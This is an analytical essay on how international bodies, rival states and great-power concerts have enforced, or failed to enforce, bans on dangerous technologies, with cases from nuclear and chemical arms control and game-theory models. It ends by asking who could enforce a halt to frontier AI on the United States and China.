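States have since created several weaker bodies. The most useful questions about each are whether it can inspect, make binding decisions and compel a state to obey.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, resembles the arrangement the consultants rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to let the agency check its nuclear material. But these countries may own enrichment plants, so the existence of a plant is not by itself a warning sign. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises open only the civilian sites they choose to inspection. A majority of the agency's 35-member board can find a country in breach and report it to the Security Council, but the agency cannot make the country comply.

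The consultants' worry about inspection proved justified in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the Iraqi government had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency then asked for wider inspections, which states may refuse. It has also revived the idea of ownership on a tiny scale. Since 2019 it has owned a reserve in Kazakhstan with enough material to fuel about one large power reactor.

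The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which began work in 1997, has stronger rights because its treaty applies the same ban to all members, including the great powers. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Most had belonged to Russia and the United States, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. No member had used this right by 2025.

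The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons depends on states to use force. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. Three days after that attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. The organisation's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Russia has faced even milder consequences within the organisation. After Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, Western governments expelled many Russian diplomats. Within the organisation, Russia failed to win re-election to the executive council in 2023.

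The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors, and governments report their own production of the gases that damage the ozone layer. Unusually, though, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on a gas the treaty already covers, and the new limit binds even the members that voted against it. The majority must include most of the developing members voting and most of the developed ones. In practice, the members have worked by consensus.

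The protocol's members can also put pressure on a state without using soldiers. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending production. The other members restricted its exports of the gases, and wealthier countries helped pay to close its factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell within about two years.

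China is a great power, and nobody needed military superiority over it. But the illegal gas was used to make cheap insulating foam, and the Chinese government had already banned the gas and had little reason to protect the producers. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan could also detect the gas in the air. A secret weapons laboratory would be much harder to detect, and the government itself would be running it.

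| Body | Inspect? | Decide? | Compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (planned, 1946) | Yes, and it would run the dangerous plants itself | Yes, within its charter | Only a token guard; states would respond to a seizure |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Yes, mainly in states without nuclear weapons | Its board can find a breach | No |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Yes, with a right to demand inspections anywhere | Yes, including suspension of a member's rights | No |
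| Montreal Protocol | No, states report their own figures | Yes, including tighter limits on listed gases | Partly, through trade and aid |

### When a government defies the inspectors

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first let inspectors in in 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council.

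The American government considered bombing North Korea's main reactor site in 1994, but a war would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to artillery fire. It negotiated instead, and North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Security Council sanctions followed but did not make it disarm.

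The consultants had wanted danger signals early enough for other countries to act. The signal about North Korea came more than thirteen years before the test. The inspectors did their job, and the other governments decided that stopping North Korea by force was not worth the consequences.

In Iran the inspectors also raised the alarm, but two governments then used force. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, mainly because Iran had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's director said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

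Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Neither the agency nor the Security Council had authorised the attacks. Iran had broken the treaty's rules, but Israel has never joined the treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons of its own.

The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants but made the inspectors' work much harder. Iran suspended cooperation in July, and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the three that the Americans had bombed. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in September. In November the agency's board demanded an account of the enriched uranium, which inspectors had been unable to verify since June. Iran responded by terminating an agreement to resume inspections. Before the attacks the agency knew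 how much of this material Iran had declared and where it was, but by the end of 2025 it no longer did.

Both cases involved countries much weaker than the United States, which chose not to fight one and attacked the other without settling what happened to its uranium. A body that relied on the same states for enforcement could expect even less help from them against Russia or China.

### Would the limits hold?

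Gromyko's complaint about interference points to one way a limited body could grow. Barnard and colleagues recognised that the Authority's reactors would produce vast amounts of energy as a by-product, and admitted that it would be hard to decide what an international agency should do with this energy inside a national economy. The line between safe and dangerous activities would also have to move as science advanced, and whoever could move it would control the limits on the Authority's power.

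Denatured fuel shows how this could happen. The consultants relied on it to make national reactors safe, though Baruch warned that the public overestimated it. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with what it described as reactor-grade plutonium. An Authority that had licensed hundreds of reactors on the assumption that denatured fuel made them safe would have had good reason to take over many of them.

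A body that controls uranium can leave most factories alone, but chemical weapons inspectors have to visit ordinary chemical plants because some ingredients of nerve agents also have civilian uses.

The best-known objection is that a body with an army strong enough to defeat a great power over one technology could also overrule it on everything else. The treaty would still limit the body's authority on paper, but no state would be strong enough to enforce that limit.

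This seems true of any body that is supposed to win such a fight, including Craig's otherwise weak world state. It does not apply when a great power cares too little to fight, as with China and CFC-11. Unfortunately, governments are likely to care a lot about the technologies that people most want to stop.

The consultants avoided the objection by leaving any fighting to states. Their Authority would own the plants, inspect and give warning. The existing bodies work roughly like this, though they own almost nothing, and none has become a general government. The Montreal Protocol's members extended it in 2016 to gases that warm the climate but do little harm to the ozone layer, though the extension binds only states that agreed to it. The record of these bodies is weaker evidence than it looks that control of one technology can stay limited, because nobody would expect a body without soldiers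 to become a world government.

Because of this separation, the inspectors' warnings no longer determine whether states use force. States did not use it against North Korea, and they used it against Iran without any request from the inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq shortly after the agency's director had told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. States with armies act on their own interests, so a body that relies on their force cannot be sure of getting it or of preventing its use.

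The consultants' plan could not guarantee stopping a great power from making bombs. If the United States had seized the Authority's plants on its own soil, the other countries could not have taken them back, but they could have seized the plants on their own soil and started making bombs too. If they had noticed within a month and every country needed a year to make a bomb, the United States would have gained a lead of about a month, plus any time it had saved by preparing in secret.

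As in Deudney's union, the prospect of such a small lead might have deterred cheating, but it could not have ruled out an arms race. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders had conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against "a nation bent on aggression", and Baruch quoted their statement in his speech.

The fourth premise of the argument for a world authority requires a power superior to every state. A body of this kind is not such a power, and can therefore stay limited. If great powers did keep out of the forbidden work under such a plan, they would do so because they expected their rivals to notice a violation and respond.

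## Can rivals hold each other to a ban with nobody above them?

Armed rivals who sign a treaty keep their weapons, so they may be able to supply the force that Hobbes thought covenants needed. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off, given how the others would respond. If governments could make such an agreement about a dangerous technology, they would not need a superior power to make them stop, and the fourth premise of the argument for a world authority would be false.

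### Punishment without a judge

Game theorists usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments decide every year whether to obey a ban or secretly break it. A government that cheats while the other obeys gets a payoff of T, for temptation. If both obey, each gets R, the reward, and if both cheat, each gets P, the punishment. A government that obeys while the other cheats gets S, the sucker's payoff. Because T > R > P > S, each government does better in any single year by cheating, whatever the other does. Both then get P, although both would prefer R.

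If the game is repeated, a government that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation later. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, describes a harsh version of this threat called the grim trigger, in which each player obeys until somebody cheats and then cheats forever. Whether the threat works depends on δ, the value today of one unit of payoff next year.

Slantchev assumes that both players see every move. Suppose instead that the other side detects cheating with probability q each year. A government that always obeys gets R on average. If it cheats for one year, it gets T for that year, which has a weight of 1 − δ in the average. The future has the remaining weight, δ, and is worth P if the other side caught the cheat and R if it didn't. So obeying is at least as good when

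R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R]

which simplifies to

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

The left-hand side is the expected later loss from cheating, and the right-hand side is the immediate gain. The same condition applies to a government that plans to keep cheating until it is caught.

For example, if T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, then q must be at least 0.11. Inspectors could miss the cheating in eight years out of nine, and a government would still gain nothing by it. Less patient governments need much closer monitoring. The minimum q rises to 0.43 when δ is 0.7, and to 1, meaning certain detection, when δ is 0.5. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a more general limit on the strength of such incentives, and that limit also depends on patience and monitoring together.

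These figures assume that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they raised one in 2 per cent of years, the grim trigger would have an 18 per cent chance of ending the ban within ten years even if everybody obeyed it. A milder punishment would do less damage. With the payoffs above and certain detection, two years of punishment are enough to deter a government whose δ is 0.9, but one year is not.

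If a ban has a fixed end date, nobody can punish cheating in the final year, so both governments cheat then. That leaves them nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments may not reason so far ahead, but a ten-year pause would probably be safer if they could renew it.

Better detection can also endanger the country under inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the country. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of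 that period limited only the building of large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections. If inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat would also leave an honest country open to attack, there may be no deal both sides can accept.

### When one success ends the game

The grim trigger works only if the victim can still punish the cheat. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, warn that with advanced AI, or with nuclear weapons in a world that had none, a single violation might make retaliation impossible. The cheat might even become the kind of superior power the treaty was meant to work without. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligent AI could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy.

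In the example above, obeying for ever is worth 3 a year, or 30 in total when δ is 0.9. A collapsed ban is worth 1 a year, or 10 in total. Suppose that a successful breakout ends the game and brings a prize worth 100, while a failed one causes the ban to collapse. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is then worth 100p + 10(1 − p) on average. Obeying is at least as good only if p is at most 20/90, or about 22 per cent.

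These numbers are invented too. The example assumes that a government gets one attempt, that its rival always responds if it finds out in time, and that both governments maximise their expected payoff. Even so, it shows how much harder the task has become. The rival now has to stop at least 78 per cent of attempts before they succeed, whereas catching the cheat in one year out of nine was enough before.

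Whether rivals can hold each other to a ban depends largely on how long a breakout takes, meaning the time a violator needs to build the banned technology. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a breakout each month, and their governments then need six months to stop it. If the breakout takes two years, the inspectors have 18 months to notice it and miss it only 15 per cent of the time, so the ban holds. If it takes one year, they have six months and miss it 53 per cent of the time, which is too often for the ban to hold.

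Other models give quite different limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using devices in AI chips to enforce agreements, concludes that on its assumptions a government would need odds of 3 to 1 in its favour before breakout looked rational, which is a limit of 75 per cent. The invented example would give the same limit if the prize were worth about 37 instead of 100, so the limit depends heavily on how much governments think they would win.

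Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. In the main example, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter the follower from a secret advance. But if the follower tried anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A ban could therefore deter a government that calculated correctly but offer little protection against one that misjudged its chances. Gan also finds that if two countries are equally advanced and any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring will deter cheating, because a country that cheats is ahead as soon as it starts.

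### Can shared fear replace an enforcer?

So far we have assumed that the technology is safe for the winner. Suppose instead that the builder expects a 50 per cent chance that the technology will destroy it, and counts destruction as a payoff of 0. A successful breakout is then worth only 50, and the limit on p rises to 50 per cent. If the builder expects a 70 per cent chance of destruction, success is worth 30, the same as obeying, so the builder never gains by breaking out.

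| Builder's estimate of the danger | Value of a successful breakout | The ban holds if breakout succeeds at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 22% of the time |
| 25% | 75 | 31% of the time |
| 50% | 50 | 50% of the time |
| 60% | 40 | 67% of the time |
| 70% | 30 | 100% of the time |

The table probably understates the effect, because it gives destruction a payoff of 0, only 10 points below a collapsed ban. If destruction counted as −100, breakout would stop being worthwhile at a danger of 35 per cent. A government's own belief in the danger can therefore partly substitute for outside enforcement.

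*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but would rather race than hold back alone. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. Inspections would still help, mainly by reassuring governments that already want to comply.

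*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models how much two governments must fear losing control of the technology before both pause. If both think losing control would be bad enough compared with the prize for winning, each pauses out of self-interest. With less fear, the result may be a trust dilemma or an outright race. The leader may also pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. An outright race is most likely when the two are nearly level. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so its thresholds are no more reliable than that figure.

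All of this requires the governments to share the fear. A government that puts the danger at 25 per cent will take a gamble that would deter one that puts it at 60 per cent, so a ban depends on how dangerous its most optimistic member believes the technology to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt, acknowledges that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one. Safety research during a ban could also weaken the ban by reducing the fear. That would be fine if the technology had become safe, but a government could wrongly believe that it had.

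A more serious problem is that fear can deter the victim from punishing as well as the cheat from cheating. In Gan's example, one country advancing alone runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, while two countries racing run a 40 per cent risk. If the risk from racing rose above about 53 per cent and nothing else changed, the victim would do better to keep waiting than to restart its own programme. A cheat that knew this would have little reason to fear detection.

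This problem is worst when most of the danger comes from racing. If the technology is nearly as dangerous for a careful builder working alone, the cheat should fear it too. In the same example, a secret advance is no longer worthwhile once the risk to a lone builder exceeds 34 per cent, even if nobody responds. The victim might also have safer responses than joining the race, such as sabotage, which some proposals for deterring AI projects rely on.

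### Three treaties in practice

The INF Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals will sometimes accept close inspection. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For thirteen years, inspectors could visit former missile sites at short notice, and each country kept inspectors permanently outside a factory in the other. At the Soviet factory in Votkinsk, the Americans X-rayed missiles leaving the plant, because the first stage of a permitted missile closely resembled that of a banned one. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power only two years before the treaty, which fits the argument of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, that political change inside a country can make arms control between enemies possible.

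The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The American government later said that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. It accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. The Americans had another reason to leave, since China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the type it banned.

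If the American account is right, the punishment came about a decade after the cheating began. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the US government typically hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. So q in the formula should be the chance that cheating brings a response, which can be much lower than the chance that somebody notices. If a treaty has many parties, q could be lower still, because each may leave the punishing to the others.

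The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. Each superpower could defend two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration wanted both a more stable rivalry and an advantage over the Soviet Union. The treaty had no inspectors, but the large radars that a national missile defence needed took years to build and were visible from space. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied for years that this was a violation, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar.

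The treaty worked much as the theory predicts. Cheating was slow and easy to see, so the other side had time to respond. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States left it in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia objected, but it had enough missiles to overwhelm any defence the Americans could build soon.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also of 1972, had no inspections. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. It became part of a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The Americans suspected the truth, but they learned the scale of the programme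 only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

No one could reliably detect Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States did not respond to them by restarting its own germ-weapons programme. The convention survived mainly because the Americans didn't think they needed germ weapons.

The strategist Colin Gray concluded that arms control is "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". Deudney quotes this line in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* as typical of a school he rejects. He attributes the collapse of recent treaties to states that failed to maintain measures that had made the world safer. He is probably right that many of the treaties helped. But a ban enforced by rivals works only if they maintain it for as long as the danger lasts,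 and these states did not maintain the treaties.

### Has a great power ever given up a weapon it could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues are more precise than Gray. They say there is no clear historical case of great powers agreeing not to develop an important weapon unless they had a ready substitute for it.

The three treaties are consistent with this. After the INF Treaty, both countries could still reach the same targets with missiles launched from submarines and aircraft. Missile defences of the 1970s did not work well, and each superpower could protect itself by threatening to retaliate. As for germ weapons, Emery-Xu and colleagues quote British analysts who saw a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb", and the government that thought the weapons redundant gave them up. The Soviet Union cheated, but it seems to have wanted germ weapons, since it employed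 tens of thousands of people to make them, so its cheating strengthens the larger claim.

Emery-Xu and colleagues are less convincing when they say that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. Their own list of treaties includes the INF Treaty, which provided for inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an "intrusive" verification regime. They also describe the ABM Treaty as a limit on deployment, although it banned developing and testing missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

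The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best candidate for a case of rivals holding each other to a ban with nobody above them. Battleships were among the most powerful weapons of their day, and Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to scrap many of them and stop building new ones for ten years. The treaty slowed the arms race for more than a decade, but the three countries kept large fleets, including battleships, and built more heavy cruisers instead of new battleships. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the naval race soon resumed.

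So the claim holds, but it is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it sounds. Great powers have seldom seriously tried to ban a weapon they could not replace. If they had tried three times, with a one in three chance of success each time, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance that all three attempts would fail. "Ready substitute" is also a loose term, because any great power that gives up a weapon and survives must be defending itself with something else, which a critic can call the substitute.

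These governments also didn't think that building the weapon was likely to destroy them, so the record hardly tests whether shared fear could sustain a ban. The closest case is germ weapons, which can infect the country that makes them. The Soviet programme continued for more than a decade after a leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, but that danger was far smaller than the one that would make a breakout irrational in the table above.

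## Can a few great powers enforce limits together?

Rivals who can hold each other to a limit might also impose it on everyone else, as the members of a great-power concert try to do. They are few enough to monitor each other. They meet regularly, state which interests they will fight for, and avoid taking anything that would alarm the rest. When a weaker state causes trouble, they agree among themselves what it must do and press it to comply.

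### The Concert of Europe

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia set up the best-known concert in 1815, after defeating Napoleon, and admitted France in 1818. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, identifies four rules. The great powers alone would settle Europe's affairs. None of them would change a border without consulting the others. They would meet when a crisis arose, and they would favour conservative monarchies over revolutionary governments. He counts 26 meetings up to 1913, though the Concert never had a permanent staff or much written procedure.

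These rules affected small states most. At the Congress of Vienna, the powers took about half of Saxony from its king, who had stayed loyal to Napoleon for too long. According to Slantchev's *Territory and Commitment* (2005), their envoys told the furious king they had come "not to have his opinion, but his consent". In 1821, Austria invaded Naples and restored the old regime after rebels had forced the king to accept a constitution. Britain objected to any general right to put down revolutions but did not try to stop Austria.

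The Concert did better over Belgium, which rebelled against its Dutch king in 1830. Prussia was tempted to help the Dutch, but France threatened to fight if it did. France was tempted to annex part of Belgium, but its government knew this would mean war with all the others. The five powers met in London and made Belgium an independent and neutral state. When the Dutch invaded in 1831, French troops drove them out and then withdrew.

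In 1840 four of Europe's five great powers opposed the fifth, France. Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, had taken Syria from the Ottoman sultan with French support, and the four agreed to make him give it up. France mobilised nearly half a million men, but the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, bet correctly that it would not fight. By the end of October the warlike French prime minister had left office, and British ships and Ottoman troops soon pushed the Egyptians out of Syria. France rejoined the other powers the next year.

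### Why it held, and why it broke

Slantchev thinks the Concert was a self-enforcing agreement. The map drawn in 1815 satisfied the strongest powers, and any large change to it would have hurt enough of the others to produce a coalition able to resist it. Nobody had a duty to enforce the settlement. A British memorandum of 1818 said the treaties left enforcement to whichever injured states chose to act.

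Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, also rejects the idea that European rulers had simply become more peaceful, and credits three arrangements instead: guarantees and duties among the great powers, a separation between European politics and quarrels overseas, and a belt of smaller states that kept the great powers apart. Lascurettes gives more weight to shared rules and the habit of meeting. For example, the powers took care not to humiliate each other, and a government that gave way on one question could expect some goodwill on the next.

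The crisis of 1840 fits Slantchev's account very well, but the Greek revolt against the Ottomans in 1821 is harder for it to explain. Slantchev accepts that Tsar Alexander could have gone to war for the Greeks without facing a hostile coalition, yet Alexander waited for the other powers' approval and never got it. Slantchev argues that Russia had gained so much in 1815 that it did not want to endanger the system. But Alexander's successor, Nicholas, inherited the same gains and went to war with the Ottomans in 1828. So the territorial settlement can't explain everything, and it seems to have mattered who was tsar.

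Historians also disagree about when the Concert ended. Lascurettes traces its collapse to the revolutions of 1848, which drove the last of its founders, the Austrian statesman Metternich, from power. The new leaders had little experience of working together and had to worry more about public opinion at home. In 1853 a dispute over Christians in the Ottoman Empire led Russia to occupy Ottoman territory. A conference in Vienna produced a compromise, but it failed, and in 1854 Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimean War, which killed hundreds of thousands of people.

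The great powers kept the peace among themselves for 38 years, partly by threatening war. When one of them ignored that threat, the others had no way to stop it short of war.

### Roosevelt's policemen and the veto

According to Lascurettes, President Franklin Roosevelt used the Concert as a guide in planning what became the United Nations Security Council. The League of Nations had failed to stop Japan, Italy or Germany in the 1930s, and Roosevelt wanted a small group with real force. In 1942 he told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China should act as the world's policemen and that other countries should disarm. At Tehran the next year he told Stalin that if a country threatened the peace, the four would close its borders to trade and, in serious cases, send an ultimatum and then bomb it.

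This was a plan for a few armed states to deny weapons to everybody else, and it had no way to deal with one of those states breaking the law. Middle-sized allies disliked it, and Aspenia Online names Canada and Australia among the loudest objectors.

The plan survived in a milder form. The Security Council, which has five permanent members because France joined the original four, can order sanctions that bind every member of the United Nations, or authorise war. But any of the five can veto such a decision, even one aimed at itself. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. The founders did this on purpose, because neither Stalin nor the American Senate would have accepted a Council that could order action against their country. In February 2022, eleven of the fifteen members voted for a resolution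 deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it.

Lascurettes thinks the Concert of Europe gained from having no formal veto. A power that disliked a plan could stand aside, as Britain did over Naples, while the others went ahead. If Prussia had held a veto in 1815, he argues, the quarrel over Saxony could have wrecked the Congress of Vienna. But standing aside only works when the others can manage without the objector. China accounts for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade, so even without a veto it could ruin any sanctions on North Korea by continuing to trade.

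### What the powers did to North Korea

Five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council unanimously banned trade with the country in heavy weapons and in materials for nuclear weapons and missiles. The Council tightened the sanctions after each later nuclear test, and every sanctions resolution on North Korea through 2017 passed unanimously. The United States and the Soviet Union had worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons even during the Cold War, but they had never jointly put this much economic pressure on a country.

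The Council imposed its harshest measures in 2016 and 2017. It banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited the country's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, and told other countries to send North Korean workers home within two years. By South Korean estimates, North Korea's exports fell by 86 per cent in 2018. The United States could not have done this alone, because it had almost no trade with North Korea to cut off. The sanctions hurt enough that in 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to close his main nuclear complex if most of the recent sanctions were lifted, but President Trump turned him down.

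Even so, North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. It had tested four of them before the Council first restricted its coal exports. The sanctions were also only as strict as the most reluctant permanent member would allow. In September 2017 the United States proposed a complete oil embargo but dropped it to win Chinese and Russian votes. China opposed North Korea's nuclear program but was more concerned about the country collapsing on its border.

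Cooperation between the powers then broke down. In May 2022, three months after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to tighten the sanctions on North Korea again. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had reported on violations since 2009. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. Russia complained that the panel served Western interests and wanted an expiry date for the sanctions themselves. But the experts had also been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for use in Ukraine, which the sanctions forbid. The panel closed at the end of April. In June Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty, and by the end of the year North Korean soldiers were fighting for Russia.

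The sanctions remain in force because lifting them would require a Council vote, which the United States could veto. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. The team can publish what it finds, but it has no United Nations mandate and no way to make Russia comply.

Agreement among the great powers was enough to cut off most of North Korea's exports, but it came too late to keep the country from getting the bomb. Their cooperation then depended on events unrelated to North Korea. Once Russia wanted artillery shells more than a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons, it stopped enforcing the ban and helped North Korea evade it.

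### A new concert?

*The New Concert of Powers* (Haass and Kupchan, 2021) proposed a global concert of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. The six members would keep senior diplomats at a permanent headquarters, perhaps in Geneva or Singapore. There would be no vetoes, formal votes or binding commitments. Members would try to reach agreement in private and then leave other bodies, such as the United Nations, to carry it out. They would discuss, for instance, the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran, and rules for new technologies, including artificial intelligence.

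Members could still act alone when they thought their vital interests were at stake. But if one member became an aggressor that routinely threatened the others, the rest would expel it and unite against it. Haass and Kupchan did not think Russia or China had reached that point.

Eleven months later Russia invaded Ukraine. Nicu Popescu, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, had already argued, in an exchange that Majalla republished, that even if such a concert had existed when Russia first sent troops into Ukraine in 2014, China would have been unlikely to join Western sanctions. In 2022 China and India refused to impose sanctions and bought more Russian oil. A concert might have given its members better warning of each other's intentions, which Haass and Kupchan saw as one of its main benefits, but it seems unlikely that the other five would have united against Russia. Kupchan still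 favours the general idea. In Georgetown University's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, he calls for several concerts to coordinate a world in which each region keeps its own rules.

Another objection is that nobody would have chosen these six to speak for the world. Aspenia Online doubts that Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey, Iran or Indonesia would be content to rank below them. In Project Syndicate's *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, a shorter version of their essay, Haass and Kupchan accept that a concert would reinforce inequality between states, but they think its effectiveness would justify this. Two other critics in the Majalla exchange, Alan Alexandroff and Colin Bradford, would rather strengthen the G-20, where more countries could mediate between the great powers. Haass and Kupchan reply that a group of twenty is more unwieldy than a group of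 six.

Haass and Kupchan are probably right about the bargaining, but enforcing a ban afterwards depends on ports, banks and customs officers in countries that had no say in it. A ban that exempts the countries that wrote it also gives the others a reason to defy it. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty for that reason, and it tested bombs in 1974 and 1998. Haass and Kupchan now offer India a seat in their concert for reasons to do with its size, but a government outside the concert could easily conclude that building the forbidden weapon is a good way to get in.

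Critics also fear that a concert would divide the world into spheres of influence, with each great power free to dominate its neighbours. Haass and Kupchan say that theirs would not allow this, but the historical evidence is against them. Lascurettes quotes an earlier book by Kupchan that credits spheres of influence with preventing disputes that could have split the Concert of Europe. Geoffrey Roberts, in *Responsibility to Protect*, thinks the wartime plan for a lasting alliance of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed partly because it contained no explicit agreement on spheres. If great powers cooperate best when each has its own sphere, each will also want to protect the states inside it. China's caution over North Korea is an example. Some countries could then escape a ban because a great power protects them.

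### Who stops the members?

The crisis of 1840 shows that a concert can sometimes restrain one of its own members, but France was fairly weak. Slantchev reports that in 1816 France had 132,000 soldiers, while the other four powers had about 1.4 million between them. Russia alone had 800,000, more than the rest of the concert combined, though he warns that this figure exaggerates how ready they were to fight. At the Congress of Vienna, Russia demanded and got most of Poland despite opposition from Britain, Austria and France.

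Popescu objects that in a new concert, nuclear weapons would put every member that has them in Russia's position. He argues that the old concert worked because some members could credibly threaten to attack another, which hardly anyone can do to a nuclear power. Haass and Kupchan would rely on dialogue and peer pressure instead. These may be enough to settle disputes in which the members care more about good relations than about winning, but they are unlikely to make a member give up a weapon it thinks it needs.

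A concert could still greatly reduce the number of states that have to restrain themselves. In the earlier example, twenty states that were each 99 per cent reliable each year had about a 13 per cent chance of all holding back for ten years. If five of the twenty form a concert and reliably stop the other fifteen, the ten-year chance rises to about 61 per cent. All the remaining risk comes from the five. Over a century, the chance is still below 1 per cent.

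For the fifteen, the concert is the superior power that the fourth premise of the argument for a world authority requires, though it is not a world government. The five have no such power above them, so they will hold back only if they fear how the others would respond or see no advantage in building the technology. If only the great powers could build it, the concert would have no one else to stop and would be little more than an arms control agreement with regular meetings.

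## Who would enforce a halt to frontier AI on the United States and China?

A concert of great powers trying to halt frontier AI would have almost nobody to stop except its own members. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, describes the United States and China as far ahead of every other country in developing AI. A halt would have to bind both, and each is too strong for anyone but the other to coerce.

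There are four main proposals for enforcing a halt. The United States and China could run a treaty together, threaten to sabotage each other's projects, hand all advanced AI development to one international laboratory, or leave enforcement to whichever of them becomes strong enough to overrule the other. Each would require someone to detect a breach, rule that it is one, and make the offender stop, even if the offender is the strongest country involved.

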